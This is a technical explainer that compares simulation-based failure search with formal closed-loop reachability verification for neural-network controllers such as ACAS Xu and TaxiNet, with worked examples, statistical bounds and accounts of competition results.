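# Failure search and formal closed-loop verification compared on the same learned controllers

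## Two ways to check a learned controller

A learned controller is a trained network or policy that chooses the control actions of a physical system, such as the turn rate of an aircraft or the torque on a robot's joint. A controller that behaves well in training may still fail in other situations, so engineers check it before they rely on it. In failure search, also called falsification, they simulate the controller and its system many times and look for a run that ends in an accident. In formal verification, they compute bounds on everything the controller and the system can do together, and try to prove from those bounds that no run ends in an accident.

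Researchers have applied both methods to three groups of controllers in particular.

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that periodically advises the aircraft to carry on or to turn left or right, weakly or strongly. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020), the original design stores its advisories in lookup tables of over 2 gigabytes, too much for older avionics, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks, totaling about 3 megabytes, to replace them.

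TaxiNet is a family of image networks that estimate a taxiing aircraft's distance from the runway centreline and its heading error from a camera picture. A steering rule uses these estimates to correct both. No simple equation links the aircraft's position to the picture's pixels, so a verifier needs a perception surrogate, a generative model that replaces the camera and whose images the verifier can bound.

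Benchmark policies are small networks that control standard simulated systems such as pendulums, a quadrotor or a docking spacecraft. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve such benchmarks from a yearly friendly competition between verification tools. Some of the controllers were trained by reinforcement learning, and others were trained to imitate an existing controller.

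### The closed loop and the safety property

A closed loop is a controller and a physical system run together, so that each action changes the next input. One equation describes a step of it:

$$s_{t+1} = f\big(s_t,\ \pi(o_t),\ x_t\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the system at step $t$, $o_t$ is what the controller observes of that state, $\pi$ is the controller, and $x_t$ is a disturbance, meaning anything the controller does not choose, such as wind, sensor error or a pilot's delay. The function $f$ is the plant model, the equations that represent the physical system in the analysis. For ACAS Xu, the state holds the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, the "ownship" that carries the system and the "intruder" it must avoid. The observation expresses the same information as the distance between the aircraft, two angles, the two speeds and the time until they lose vertical separation.

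The two research communities write this step differently, and the difference reflects what each method needs. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, shorten it to $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, x_t)$ and hide the controller inside $f$. A search can treat the system as a black box, because it only has to run the system and look at the outcome. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, spell out every part:

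$$\text{next}(s) = \{\, s + (F(s) + B\,u(s) + \epsilon)\,\delta \;:\; \epsilon \in E \,\}$$

where $F$ describes how the system moves by itself, $u$ is the controller, $B$ describes how its commands act on the system, $\delta$ is the length of a time step and $E$ is the set of disturbances the analysis allows. The result is a set of next states, one for each disturbance in $E$. A verifier has to carry that whole set forward, and for this it usually needs the equations and the network weights in the open.

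A safety property names an unsafe set $A$ and a horizon of $T$ steps, and requires that no run enter $A$ within the horizon. Let $R_t$ be the reachable set at step $t$, meaning all the states in which the closed loop can be after $t$ steps, from any permitted starting state and under any permitted disturbances. The property then reads

$$R_t \cap A = \emptyset \quad \text{for every } t = 0, 1, \dots, T.$$

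In the aircraft studies, the unsafe event is a near mid-air collision (NMAC). Corso and colleagues give the usual definition, in which the aircraft are simultaneously less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically.

### Properties of one decision

Much of the literature on verifying neural networks deals with narrower, open-loop properties. An open-loop property requires the output of a single network evaluation to satisfy some condition for every input in some set. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) gives the example of an original ACAS Xu property that requires a turn command whenever the intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

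Satisfying this property does not guarantee that the aircraft avoids a collision. A controller could alternate between a strong left turn (3 degrees per second) and a strong right turn, holding each for one second. Every command would satisfy the property, but the aircraft's heading would never move more than 3 degrees from where it began, and the aircraft would keep flying towards the intruder. To rule this out, an analysis has to include how the aircraft responds to a command and what the controller commands afterwards, and an open-loop property covers neither. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) makes the general point that a policy can be robust to small input errors at each step and still become unsafe over a long run, because the errors compound.

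A network can also violate an open-loop property without making the closed loop unsafe, because the violating input may describe a situation the closed loop never enters.

Open-loop results are far more common in the literature than closed-loop ones. In Marzari and colleagues' table of methods, all but three entries analyse single steps. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest edition of the yearly contest for network verifiers, which still includes an ACAS Xu benchmark. The benchmark's specifications are open-loop, so a tool can prove all of them without showing that two aircraft stay apart.

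### What each method can conclude

Failure search looks for one starting state and one sequence of disturbances that lead to the unsafe set. A safety property forbids a bad event, so a single finite run that contains the event disproves the property for the simulated system, and anyone can replay the run to check. However, ordinary simulators round numbers, so a run that only just enters the unsafe set might do so only because of rounding. Some tools in the ARCH competition therefore recompute the run with guaranteed error bounds before they report a violation.

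A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. Corso and colleagues point out that proving the absence of failures by sampling could take a prohibitively large, possibly infinite, number of runs. Engineers do accept a system after enough runs without a failure, but they also rely on a judgement about how well those runs covered the possibilities. For example, Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million random encounters each on an ACAS Xu controller that they had already shown to be unsafe. In one of their two flight settings, at least 93 of the batches contained no collision.

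Verification tries to prove that no reachable state is unsafe. The exact reachable set $R_t$ usually can't be computed. Clavière and colleagues note that the safety question is undecidable when the plant model is non-linear, so no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Verifiers therefore compute an over-approximation $\tilde R_t$, which contains all of $R_t$ and usually some unreachable states. If $\tilde R_t$ doesn't overlap the unsafe set at any step, neither does $R_t$, and the controller is safe from every starting state in the region under analysis. No number of simulations can prove this, because the region contains infinitely many starting states.

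If $\tilde R_t$ touches the unsafe set, the check is inconclusive, because a real run may reach that set or only the surplus states may. In the 2026 ARCH competition, the tool CORA could not decide one double-pendulum benchmark that two other tools proved safe after splitting the starting region into smaller boxes.

A verification method is *sound* if every system it classifies as safe is safe. Clavière and colleagues call a method *complete* if every system it classifies as unsafe is unsafe. Others, including Akinwande and colleagues, call a method incomplete when it may stop without an answer. The two usages agree if a failure to prove safety counts as classifying the system as unsafe, because an incomplete method then sometimes classifies a safe system as unsafe.

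A verifier is sound only with respect to a model of the system. Bak and Tran prove their method sound for a controller whose inputs they first round to a grid, and they warn that the original controller may be unsafe even if the rounded one is safe. Their completeness theorem is unusual for the same reason. It guarantees that repeatedly refining the grid will eventually either prove some rounded version safe or find a real failure of the original controller. Software errors can also break soundness, and Bak and Tran note that floating-point errors have made some network verifiers unsound.

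A verifier can return three verdicts on a region. *Verified* means that it proved the region safe, *falsified* means that it found a concrete failure there, and *unresolved* means that it did neither. The table compares these verdicts, and the two possible outcomes of a failure search, with the truth about the model.

| Outcome | Model is safe | Model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Search finds a failure | Cannot happen | Correct |
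| Search finds no failure | True, but unproved | **Miss** |
| Verifier: verified | Correct, with proof | Cannot happen if the method is sound |
| Verifier: falsified | Cannot happen | Correct |
| Verifier: unresolved | **False alarm**, if the tool reports a possible violation | Real failure left undecided |

A miss is a real failure that the search did not find. A false alarm is a possible violation that appears only because the computed set is too large. An unresolved verdict is not always an alarm, since a tool may run out of time.

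The table also does not show that the two methods report results at different scales. A search returns individual runs, while a verifier returns verdicts on regions, and one bad starting state makes a whole region unsafe. A count of failures and a percentage of verified regions therefore measure different things, even for the same controller.

Ladner and colleagues say that the right answer to a contest problem is generally not known in advance. When tools disagree, the organisers require the tool that claims a violation to produce a counterexample that works. A wrong answer loses 150 points, a correct one earns 10, and "unknown" loses none, so a tool does better by returning "unknown" than by guessing.

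### When a comparison is matched

The "cannot happen" entries in the table hold only if the comparison is matched, meaning that both methods use the same network weights, dynamics, set of disturbances, starting states and safety property. Many published pairs share a name but few of these elements.

The results of the two methods can be compared directly only when both check the same network weights. Other researchers obtained safety proofs for HorizontalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu. Bak and Tran point out that HorizontalCAS has fewer networks, half as many neurons per layer and a smaller operating range than the system they studied, and that the proofs assume one fixed speed for each aircraft. A simulated collision on ACAS Xu therefore does not contradict a proof about HorizontalCAS.

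Differences in the dynamics can be harder to spot because they often lie in the timing. Three tools in the 2026 ARCH competition verified the single-pendulum controller with each command held constant until the next sample. A fourth tool, immrax, let the command change continuously, and the same network then violates its specification. The two ACAS Xu analyses also differ in timing. In the model of Clavière and colleagues, the aircraft carries out an advisory one control period after the measurement it is based on, while Bak and Tran assume that the aircraft responds immediately.

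Disturbances and starting states need particular care because the two methods describe them differently. A search often draws them from a probability distribution, which may give almost no weight to some possibilities, whereas a verifier treats every member of a set alike. An earlier evaluation of the ACAS Xu networks simulated 1.5 million encounters with sensor noise and with manoeuvres drawn from a statistical model of real flights. For their comparison, Bak and Tran kept the number of encounters but removed the noise and sampled uniformly over the whole operating range, to match the assumptions of their proof. Clavière and colleagues start the intruder 8,000 feet away with both speeds fixed, while Bak and Tran start it more than 60,760 feet away and vary both speeds, so these two verification studies are not matched either.

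The property being checked can also differ. Bak and Tran check for a collision once a second, while Clavière and colleagues cover every instant in between. Numerical tolerance can change the property too. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that met the specification only to within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could then both count as correct, because one tool could prove the exact property while another found a counterexample to the loosened one. Since 2026, only a counterexample that meets the exact specification can overturn a proof.

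Two results obtained under different conditions can still be informative together if one set of conditions contains the other. A failure under narrow conditions is also a failure under any wider conditions that include them, and a proof under wide conditions covers every narrower case. The reverse inferences do not hold. Bak and Tran assume perfect sensors, instant compliance with advisories and an intruder that flies straight. A collision under those assumptions is also a failure in any wider model that includes the same encounter, but a proof under them would not cover noisy sensors or an intruder that turns.

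## How failure search works and what a clean result means

A failure search can treat the system under test as a black box, as long as it can set the disturbances in each simulation and detect whether the run reached the unsafe set. Corso and colleagues call a system a black box if its internal model is unknown or too complex to reason about. By that definition, a neural network whose weights are known can still be a black box if it is too large for a verifier to analyse. Search methods differ mainly in how they choose the next run.

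### Random simulation

The simplest search repeatedly draws a starting state and a sequence of disturbances at random, simulates the run and checks the outcome. Earlier outcomes don't affect later draws, which can be uniform over the permitted ranges or follow a statistical model of the conditions the system will meet in service.

*ARCH-COMP 2019 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2019) concluded that simple methods could solve many of the benchmarks in the ARCH competition's category for search tools. The latest edition, described in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), included uniform random sampling as a baseline, with ten trials per requirement and at most 1,500 simulations per trial. One requirement limits how fast a car with an automatic gearbox may go in its first eight seconds if its engine speed stays low. With a fixed format for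 the input signals, random sampling found a violation in all ten trials, while ARIsTEO, a tool that searches a fast approximate copy of the model, found one in only four.

Random sampling does badly when a failure requires a particular combination of many disturbances. Another requirement is that the same car stay below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds. To violate it, the driver has to keep the throttle high and stay off the brake for most of that time, and random inputs rarely do both. Random sampling found no violation in any of ten trials, while CRLFal, a tool based on reinforcement learning, found one in every trial, after about 31 simulations on average.

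### Minimising a distance to violation

A guided search has to know which of two safe runs came closer to an accident. Engineers often write the safety property in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about signals over time, and compute its *robustness*. This number is positive if the run satisfies the property and negative if the run violates it, and its size expresses the margin. For a near mid-air collision, with horizontal distance $d_h$ and vertical distance $d_v$ in feet, it is

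$$\rho = \min_t\ \max\big(d_h(t) - 500,\ d_v(t) - 100\big).$$

The maximum appears because the aircraft are safe as long as either distance is large enough. The minimum is the value at the worst moment of the run.

A general-purpose optimiser then searches for disturbances that minimise $\rho$. A disturbance signal can take infinitely many shapes, so tools first reduce it to a short list of numbers, such as one constant value for each of 20 time segments. In simulated annealing, the optimiser makes a small random change to the list and runs the simulation again. It keeps the change if $\rho$ falls. If $\rho$ rises by $\Delta$, it still keeps the change with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta}$, for a chosen $\beta$, so that it can leave a region where every small change raises $\rho$. Bayesian optimisation instead fits a statistical model to all the values of $\rho$ so far and uses it to choose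 the next run. Both methods need only the final value of $\rho$ from each run, not the simulator's internal state.

If each simulation is slow, a tool can search a faster approximation of the system. Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, train a neural network on recorded runs to imitate the system, search the network for a failure, and replay that failure on the original system. If the original system stays safe, they exclude that candidate and search again.

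Robustness does not always guide the search well. Suppose two aircraft are 3,000 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet apart vertically. The score is 2,500, and it stays there even if the vertical gap shrinks to nothing, so it gives the optimiser no sign that one of the two conditions for a collision has been met. Khandait and colleagues call this masking of one signal by another the scale problem. ForeSee, one of the competing tools, avoids it by scoring parts of the formula separately.

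### Adaptive stress testing

The run with the lowest robustness may also be wildly improbable. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that in many domains a failure is almost always reachable, because an oncoming car, for example, can swerve into our lane at the last moment. Adaptive stress testing (AST) therefore looks for the *most likely* failure. It needs a probability model $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ for the disturbance $x_t$ in state $s_t$, and it tries to solve

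$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{n-1}}\ \prod_{t=0}^{n-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_n \in A,$$

where $A$ is the unsafe set and $n$ is the step at which the run ends.

Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, reduce the simulator to four functions:

- *Initialise* loads a given state.
- *Step* applies one disturbance, lets the controller respond and advances the simulation by one time step.
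- *IsTerminal* reports whether the run is over.
- *IsFailure* reports whether the state is unsafe.

Reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward, then plays the part of an adversary. Its actions are the disturbances, and its reward is

$$R(s,x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is a failure} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{if the run continues} \\ -\alpha - \beta\,\mathrm{Dist}(s) & \text{if the run ends without a failure.} \end{cases}$$

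Here $\mathrm{Dist}(s)$ measures how far the final state is from a failure, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are large constants. The penalty enforces the constraint, and the logarithm turns the product in the objective into a sum, the form that reinforcement learning maximises.

Suppose, for example, that each step brings calm air with probability 0.5, a strong gust with probability 0.1, or some other condition. A run with 20 calm steps and no failure scores $20 \log 0.5 \approx -14$, minus a penalty of at least $\alpha$, say 10,000. A run with 20 gusts that ends in a crash scores far higher, about $-46$, and a crash that needs only 5 gusts and 15 calm steps scores higher still, about $-22$. The search should therefore find some failure first and then look for more likely ones.

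In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) set $\alpha$ to 10,000 and $\beta$ to 1,000 for a neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart. The disturbance is an extra sideways force on the cart. They also note that the most likely failure bounds the likelihood of every other failure. The failure a search finds gives this bound only if it is the most likely one. Even then, it does not bound the total probability of failure, since many unlikely failures can add up.

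### Tree search and deep Q-learning

Two learning algorithms recur in AST studies. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of the disturbance sequences it has tried. At a node that it has visited $N(s)$ times, it adds a new random disturbance if the node has fewer than $k N(s)^a$ branches, where $k$ and $a$ are settings. Otherwise it follows the existing branch with the highest value of

$$Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,x)}}.$$

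$Q(s,x)$ is the average reward that past runs collected after taking this branch, and $N(s,x)$ is the number of those runs. The second term favours branches that the search has rarely tried, and the constant $c$ sets its weight. When the search reaches a new node, it completes the run with random disturbances and uses the result to update $Q$ along the whole path.

This method can work even if the search cannot read the simulator's state. Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu. They had received the prototype as a compiled program with internal memory. They let the search choose *seeds*, the integers that initialise a random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the search can return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds that led there. The simulator only has to output the probability of each step, whether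 a failure occurred and how close the run came to one.

Deep Q-learning trains a neural network to predict $Q(s,x)$ for every disturbance in a finite list. After each simulated step from $s$ to $s'$, it adjusts the network so that its prediction moves towards

$$R(s,x) + \max_{x'} Q(s',x').$$

The algorithm usually applies the disturbance with the highest predicted value, and occasionally a random one to explore. It needs the state, or at least an observation of it, after every step. But the network generalizes what it learns in one state to similar states, and it can attack the controller from any starting point, whereas the tree covers only runs that begin at its root state.

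Tree search is faster than deep reinforcement learning in some experiments and slower in others. In the taxiing experiment of Julian and colleagues, tree search took 1 to 6 hours and deep Q-learning took 24 to 36. But *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that in a test of a simulated self-driving car, deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than tree search did, and found them more efficiently.

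### The bound from N clean runs

Suppose that $N$ independent random runs contain no failure. If each run fails with probability $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

For $N = 10{,}000$, the bound is about 0.0003, or one failure in 3,300 runs. If the true failure probability were higher, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. Corso and colleagues give a more general formula, Hoeffding's inequality, which yields a looser bound of about 0.014 for the same 10,000 runs. Even with the tighter bound, an engineer would need three billion clean runs to support a failure probability below one in a billion.

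A controller with a small upper bound on its failure rate can still fail. Each collision-free batch of 1.5 million encounters that Bak and Tran drew from an unsafe ACAS Xu controller would support a correct bound of 2 in a million, even though the controller does cause collisions.

The bound also applies only to the distribution the runs came from. For example, a controller might always fail when a slow intruder approaches from behind and never fail otherwise. If the sampling distribution produces such an encounter once in 100,000 draws, 10,000 runs have about a 90% chance of showing no failures. At an airfield where one encounter in 20 is of this kind, the same controller would fail in 5% of encounters, more than 160 times the bound.

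A bound under one distribution carries over to another only with extra knowledge. If no outcome is more than $M$ times as likely under the new distribution as under the old one, the failure probability under the new one is at most $3M/N$. In the example, $M$ is at least 5,000, so the bound is at least 1.5, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. If the new distribution can produce a situation that has zero probability under the old one, no finite $M$ exists.

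In the 2026 competition, ten random trials on the speeding car found no violation. If all ten ran to their limit, they made 15,000 simulations, which gives an upper bound of 0.0002 on the probability of a violation under uniformly random pedal inputs. GLLMPro, a tool that uses the language model GPT-5 to suggest inputs, found a violation of the same requirement on its first simulation in all ten of its trials.

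### Clean results from a guided search

The formula $(1-p)^N$ holds only if the runs are drawn independently from the same distribution. In a guided search, the choice of the next run depends on earlier results, and the disturbances do not follow the probability model. Ten thousand guided runs might cover the dangerous situations far better than random runs would, or they might all be small variations on one harmless encounter. The number of runs alone does not distinguish these cases, so $3/N$ does not apply.

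Repeating the entire search with fresh random seeds produces independent trials of the search. If ten trials find no failure, the chance that another run with the same tool and budget finds one is at most about 26%, with 95% confidence. This result does not bound the chance that the controller fails.

Importance sampling can correct for a deliberate bias towards failures. In the form that Corso and colleagues describe, it draws disturbance sequences $\mathbf{x}_i$ from a known distribution $q$ instead of the realistic distribution $p$, and gives a failure less weight the more $q$ exaggerates its probability:

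$$\text{estimated failure probability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in F} w_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{p(\mathbf{x}_i)}{q(\mathbf{x}_i)},$$

where $F$ contains those of the $N$ runs that ended in a failure. A failure that $q$ makes ten times as common therefore counts for a tenth. For this to work, $q$ has to give some weight to every failure that $p$ can produce. If no run fails, the sum has no terms and the estimate is zero, however badly $q$ covered the failures. A bound then again requires independent draws from $q$ and a limit on the ratio $p/q$.

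Some tools, such as Part-X, are designed to derive a guarantee from guided runs. Part-X divides the input space into regions, fits a statistical model of robustness in each, and estimates what share of the space violates the requirement. Khandait and colleagues' report gives reason for caution about these estimates. For a requirement that the car stay in second gear for a while after shifting into it, Part-X put the 95% upper bound on the failing share at zero, although all ten of its trials had found failures. Uniform random sampling took about 74 simulations on average to find a failure, which suggests that more than 1% of inputs fail.

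### Where the search breaks down

An optimiser makes no progress where the score is flat. An ACAS Xu controller chooses among five advisories, so a slight change in sensor noise may leave the advisory, the flight path and the score unchanged. AST has a similar weakness if the user leaves out the distance term. All runs without a failure then receive the same final penalty, and their rewards differ only in the probability of their disturbances. Until the search finds a failure, the reward steers it towards ordinary conditions.

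Failures can also occupy a region so small that the surrounding scores give no sign of it. One ARCH benchmark is a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network, which must keep the pressure within a narrow band. In 2019, Ernst and colleagues reported that a search using gradients, which describe how the output responds to small input changes, found violations of this requirement in all 50 trials, after about 62 simulations on average. The four other tool configurations found none in 50 trials each. The successful search also had more freedom in shaping the input signal, so the gradients may not explain the whole difference. In 2026, no competing tool found a failure of this benchmark, even though one was already known.

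The number of possible disturbance sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run and the number of disturbances per step. With 50 steps, three disturbances per step, and two settings for each disturbance, there are $2^{150}$ sequences, or about $10^{45}$. Camera images increase the number further because every pixel is a separate disturbance. Julian and colleagues therefore used a neural-network verifier to choose the pixel changes in their taxiing experiment, and searched only over how strong each change should be and which way it should push the steering.

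Even a successful search may keep finding the same failure. The AST reward does not distinguish between degrees of failure. Lee and colleagues explain that once the algorithm has found a failure, it therefore searches only for more likely paths to failure. This often means refining the accident it has already found, and Koren and colleagues acknowledge that AST is prone to such local convergence. Restarting from different situations helps, and Lee and colleagues ran separate searches from many randomly drawn encounters. But an engineer who repairs the one failure a search keeps finding may still leave others undiscovered.

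## How closed-loop reachability proves safety

Reachability analysis computes the over-approximated sets $\tilde R_t$ one step at a time. It begins with a set $\tilde R_0$ that contains all the permitted starting states and repeats three operations for each time step:

1. Find a set that contains every action the controller can choose in a state of $\tilde R_t$.
2. Use the plant model to find a set $\tilde R_{t+1}$ that contains every state to which those actions and the permitted disturbances can lead.
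3. Test whether $\tilde R_{t+1}$ overlaps the unsafe set $A$.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a widely used network verifier, calls the resulting chain of sets a forward reachable tube. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes an alternative to the third operation, in which the verifier adds the safety property as extra layers after the plant model and bounds their output.

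The proof that this procedure is sound takes one line. Let $\Phi$ turn a set of states into the exact set of their successors. If $\tilde R_t$ contains the true reachable set $R_t$, then

$$R_{t+1} = \Phi(R_t) \subseteq \Phi(\tilde R_t) \subseteq \tilde R_{t+1}.$$

The first inclusion holds because adding states to a set can't remove any of its successors, and the second because the verifier built $\tilde R_{t+1}$ to contain every successor of $\tilde R_t$. Since $\tilde R_0$ contains $R_0$, $\tilde R_t$ contains $R_t$ at every later step.

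This argument covers the plant's states only at the start and end of each time step. Xie and Alanwar (2026) explain in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* that a proof about continuous motion also needs a bound on the error of the formula that advances the plant by one time step, and a bound on the states the plant passes through during the step.

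### The link between state and action

Suppose a plant has one state variable $s$, an action $a$ changes the state to $s + a$, and the controller always chooses $a = -0.5s$. The next state is then $0.5s$. If $s$ starts between −1 and 1, the width of the true reachable set halves at every step.

A verifier that analyzes the controller separately computes that $a$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. If it then adds this range to the range of $s$, it gets a next state between −1.5 and 1.5. The computed set grows by half at each step and reaches ±7.6 after five steps, while the true set shrinks to ±0.03. The result is sound but useless, because it includes combinations of state and action that never occur, such as the state 1 with the action +0.5.

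*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) calls preserving such dependencies at every time step a key challenge of the field. The main verification methods differ mainly in how many of these dependencies they preserve and how much computation they need to do so.

### Splitting the state space into cells

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, divide the state space into small box-shaped cells. For each cell $c$, a network verifier finds the set $\mathcal{A}_c$ of actions that the controller chooses somewhere in the cell. The method assumes that the controller might choose any of these actions at any point in the cell. For each action, it bounds the set of states the plant can reach from the cell in one step and lists every cell that overlaps this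 bound as a successor of $c$.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, use the successor lists to reach a verdict on every cell. They set $F(c) = 1$ if $c$ is unsafe, and otherwise

$$F(c) = \max_{c' \in \mathrm{succ}(c)} F(c').$$

A cell therefore gets the value 1 if any of its successors has it. Dynamic programming solves the equation by starting $F$ at 0 for every cell that isn't unsafe and applying the formula repeatedly until no value changes. Cells that end at 0 are verified, and cells outside the unsafe set that end at 1 are unresolved.

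For example, a robot moves along a 4-metre track with a charging dock at 0, and the last metre of the track is unsafe. Within 1 metre of the dock, the controller keeps the robot still. Between 1 and 1.5 metres it drives forward by 1.2 metres. From 1.5 metres on, it reverses by 2.2 metres or until it hits the dock. With four cells, the method gives these results:

| Cell | Actions found | Possible next positions | Successors | $F$ |
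|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0–1 m) | stay | 0–1 m | A | 0 |
| B (1–2 m) | forward, reverse | 2.2–3.2 m, or 0 | A, C, D | 1 |
| C (2–3 m) | reverse | 0–0.8 m | A | 0 |
| D (3–4 m) | (unsafe) | | | 1 |

Cell C is verified, although it borders the unsafe cell. Cell B is unresolved because D is one of its successors. This is a false alarm, since the robot drives forward only from positions below 1.5 metres and so never gets beyond 2.7 metres. The alarm arises because the method also applied the forward action at positions such as 1.9 metres, where the controller would reverse. Cutting B in two at 1.5 metres removes the alarm, because the half nearer the dock now leads only to C and the other half leads only to A. Both halves get the value 0.

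A grid can describe a reachable set of any shape, even one with holes, because it lists cells one by one. But it loses track of which states in a cell lead to which actions. It also loses the robot's exact position at every step. If the robot lands at 2.7 metres, the analysis then treats it as if it could be anywhere in C. Smaller cells reduce both losses. Bak and Tran avoid the first loss by rounding the controller's inputs, so that every state in a cell leads to the same action.

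Julian and Kochenderfer tested the method on the mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They wanted to prove that the car always reaches the top. The proof fails if any cell can lead back to itself, because the car might then appear to stay there forever, so they kept splitting such cells and ended up with 341,523 cells. They also tried to find each cell's actions by running the controller at 100 random points. Sampling found 344,126 combinations of cell and action, while the network verifier ReluVal found 344,127 in less than half the time. Missing even one action invalidates the proof, because the computed set might no longer contain every reachable state.

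The same successor lists also support a forward analysis, which marks the starting cells, then their successors, and so on. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019), the analysis continues until the set of marked cells stops changing. If that set contains no collision cell, the aircraft stay apart for all future time, not just for a fixed number of steps. If it does contain one, the cause may be a real danger or only the coarseness of the grid. The grid for HorizontalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, had 74.1 million cells. Checking five advisories in each cell for each of 40 networks took 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time.

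### Carrying one set forward

A grid over the whole state space includes regions that no run from the starting set visits. Many verifiers instead represent the starting states as a single set and propagate it forward step by step. The representation must express how one variable depends on another to preserve the link between state and action.

| Description | Form | Dependence it can express |
|---|---|---|
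| Box | a separate range for each variable | none |
| Zonotope | $c + \sum_i \alpha_i g_i$, each $\alpha_i$ between −1 and 1 | linear |
| Star set | the same sum, with linear constraints on the $\alpha_i$ | linear, over less regular shapes |
| Polynomial zonotope | the same sum, with products and powers of the $\alpha_i$ | polynomial |
| Taylor model | a polynomial in the starting state, plus an error interval | polynomial, except for the error |

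Here $c$ and the $g_i$ are fixed vectors, and the factors $\alpha_i$ vary. Two variables depend on each other if they share a factor. In the earlier example, a zonotope describes the state as $s = \alpha$ and the action as $a = -0.5\alpha$, with the same $\alpha$ in both. Their sum is $0.5\alpha$, which is exact.

A real network is not linear, so the verifier has to enclose it between linear bounds. In a ReLU network, the most common kind in this field, each neuron computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and outputs $\max(0, z)$. If $z$ can't change sign over the set, the neuron behaves linearly and needs no approximation. If $z$ ranges from −1 to 1, its output lies between the lines $0$ and $0.5z + 0.5$. The verifier combines such lines through all the layers and obtains bounds on the whole controller:

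$$\underline{W}s + \underline{b} \;\le\; \pi(s) \;\le\; \overline{W}s + \overline{b}.$$

These bounds preserve the linear part of the link between state and action. The gap between them becomes a new factor, $\beta$, that varies independently of the state. For example, if the bounds on a controller are $-0.5s \pm 0.1$, the next state is $0.5\alpha + 0.1\beta$, which lies between −0.6 and 0.6. This range is slightly wider than the true one but much narrower than the ±1.5 from adding the ranges of state and action separately.

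Non-linear plant models need a similar approximation. A Taylor model replaces a function such as the sine with a polynomial and adds an interval that contains the error. Xie and Alanwar point out that a Taylor polynomial is built around a single point and may fit badly over a wide set, however many terms it has. They instead fit Chebyshev polynomials to the whole set.

Existing tools combine these techniques in different ways. According to Sasaki and colleagues, CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for the network and connects them to its analysis of the plant. CROWN-Reach joins linear bounds on the network to Taylor models of the plant, which preserves the link between the two. JuliaReach analyses the plant with Taylor models and the network with zonotopes. The tool immrax uses boxes or more general polytopes, together with linear bounds on the network.

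A ReLU network can also be described exactly. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) does this by adding two-valued factors that record whether each neuron is on or off. Describing a network with 125 neurons, the size of one HorizontalCAS network, takes 500 ordinary factors, 125 two-valued factors and 375 constraints. In a closed loop, the description keeps growing because the controller acts again at every step. Checking whether it overlaps the unsafe set may then require searching through a vast number of on-off combinations.

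Mixed-integer linear programs, which are optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers, use the same idea. The verifier writes the network and piecewise-linear bounds on the plant as one such problem, and a solver finds the smallest and largest possible value of each state variable at the next step. The solver considers state and action together, so it doesn't pair a state with an action the network would never output in that state. Akinwande and colleagues note that these encodings do not scale to large networks.

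### Keeping the link from step to step

A verifier can preserve dependence within a step and still lose it between steps. Suppose a plant rotates its two-dimensional state by 45 degrees at each step, and the starting set is an upright square. After one step the square stands on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 times as wide. If the verifier computes a new upright box around the previous one after every step, the box is 16 times as wide after eight steps, although the true set has returned to where it began. This growth is called the wrapping effect. A zonotope avoids it here because its vectors $g_i$ turn with the set.

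Akinwande and colleagues call the step-by-step method with boxes *concrete* reachability. In *symbolic* reachability, the verifier expresses each later state through linear bounds in the starting state and the disturbances so far. These bounds preserve dependence between variables and across time. The verifier still has to run a concrete pass first, because the linear bounds hold only over a known range of states. Their verifier, CLIPPER, uses the concrete method by default and switches to the symbolic one at steps where the safety check fails.

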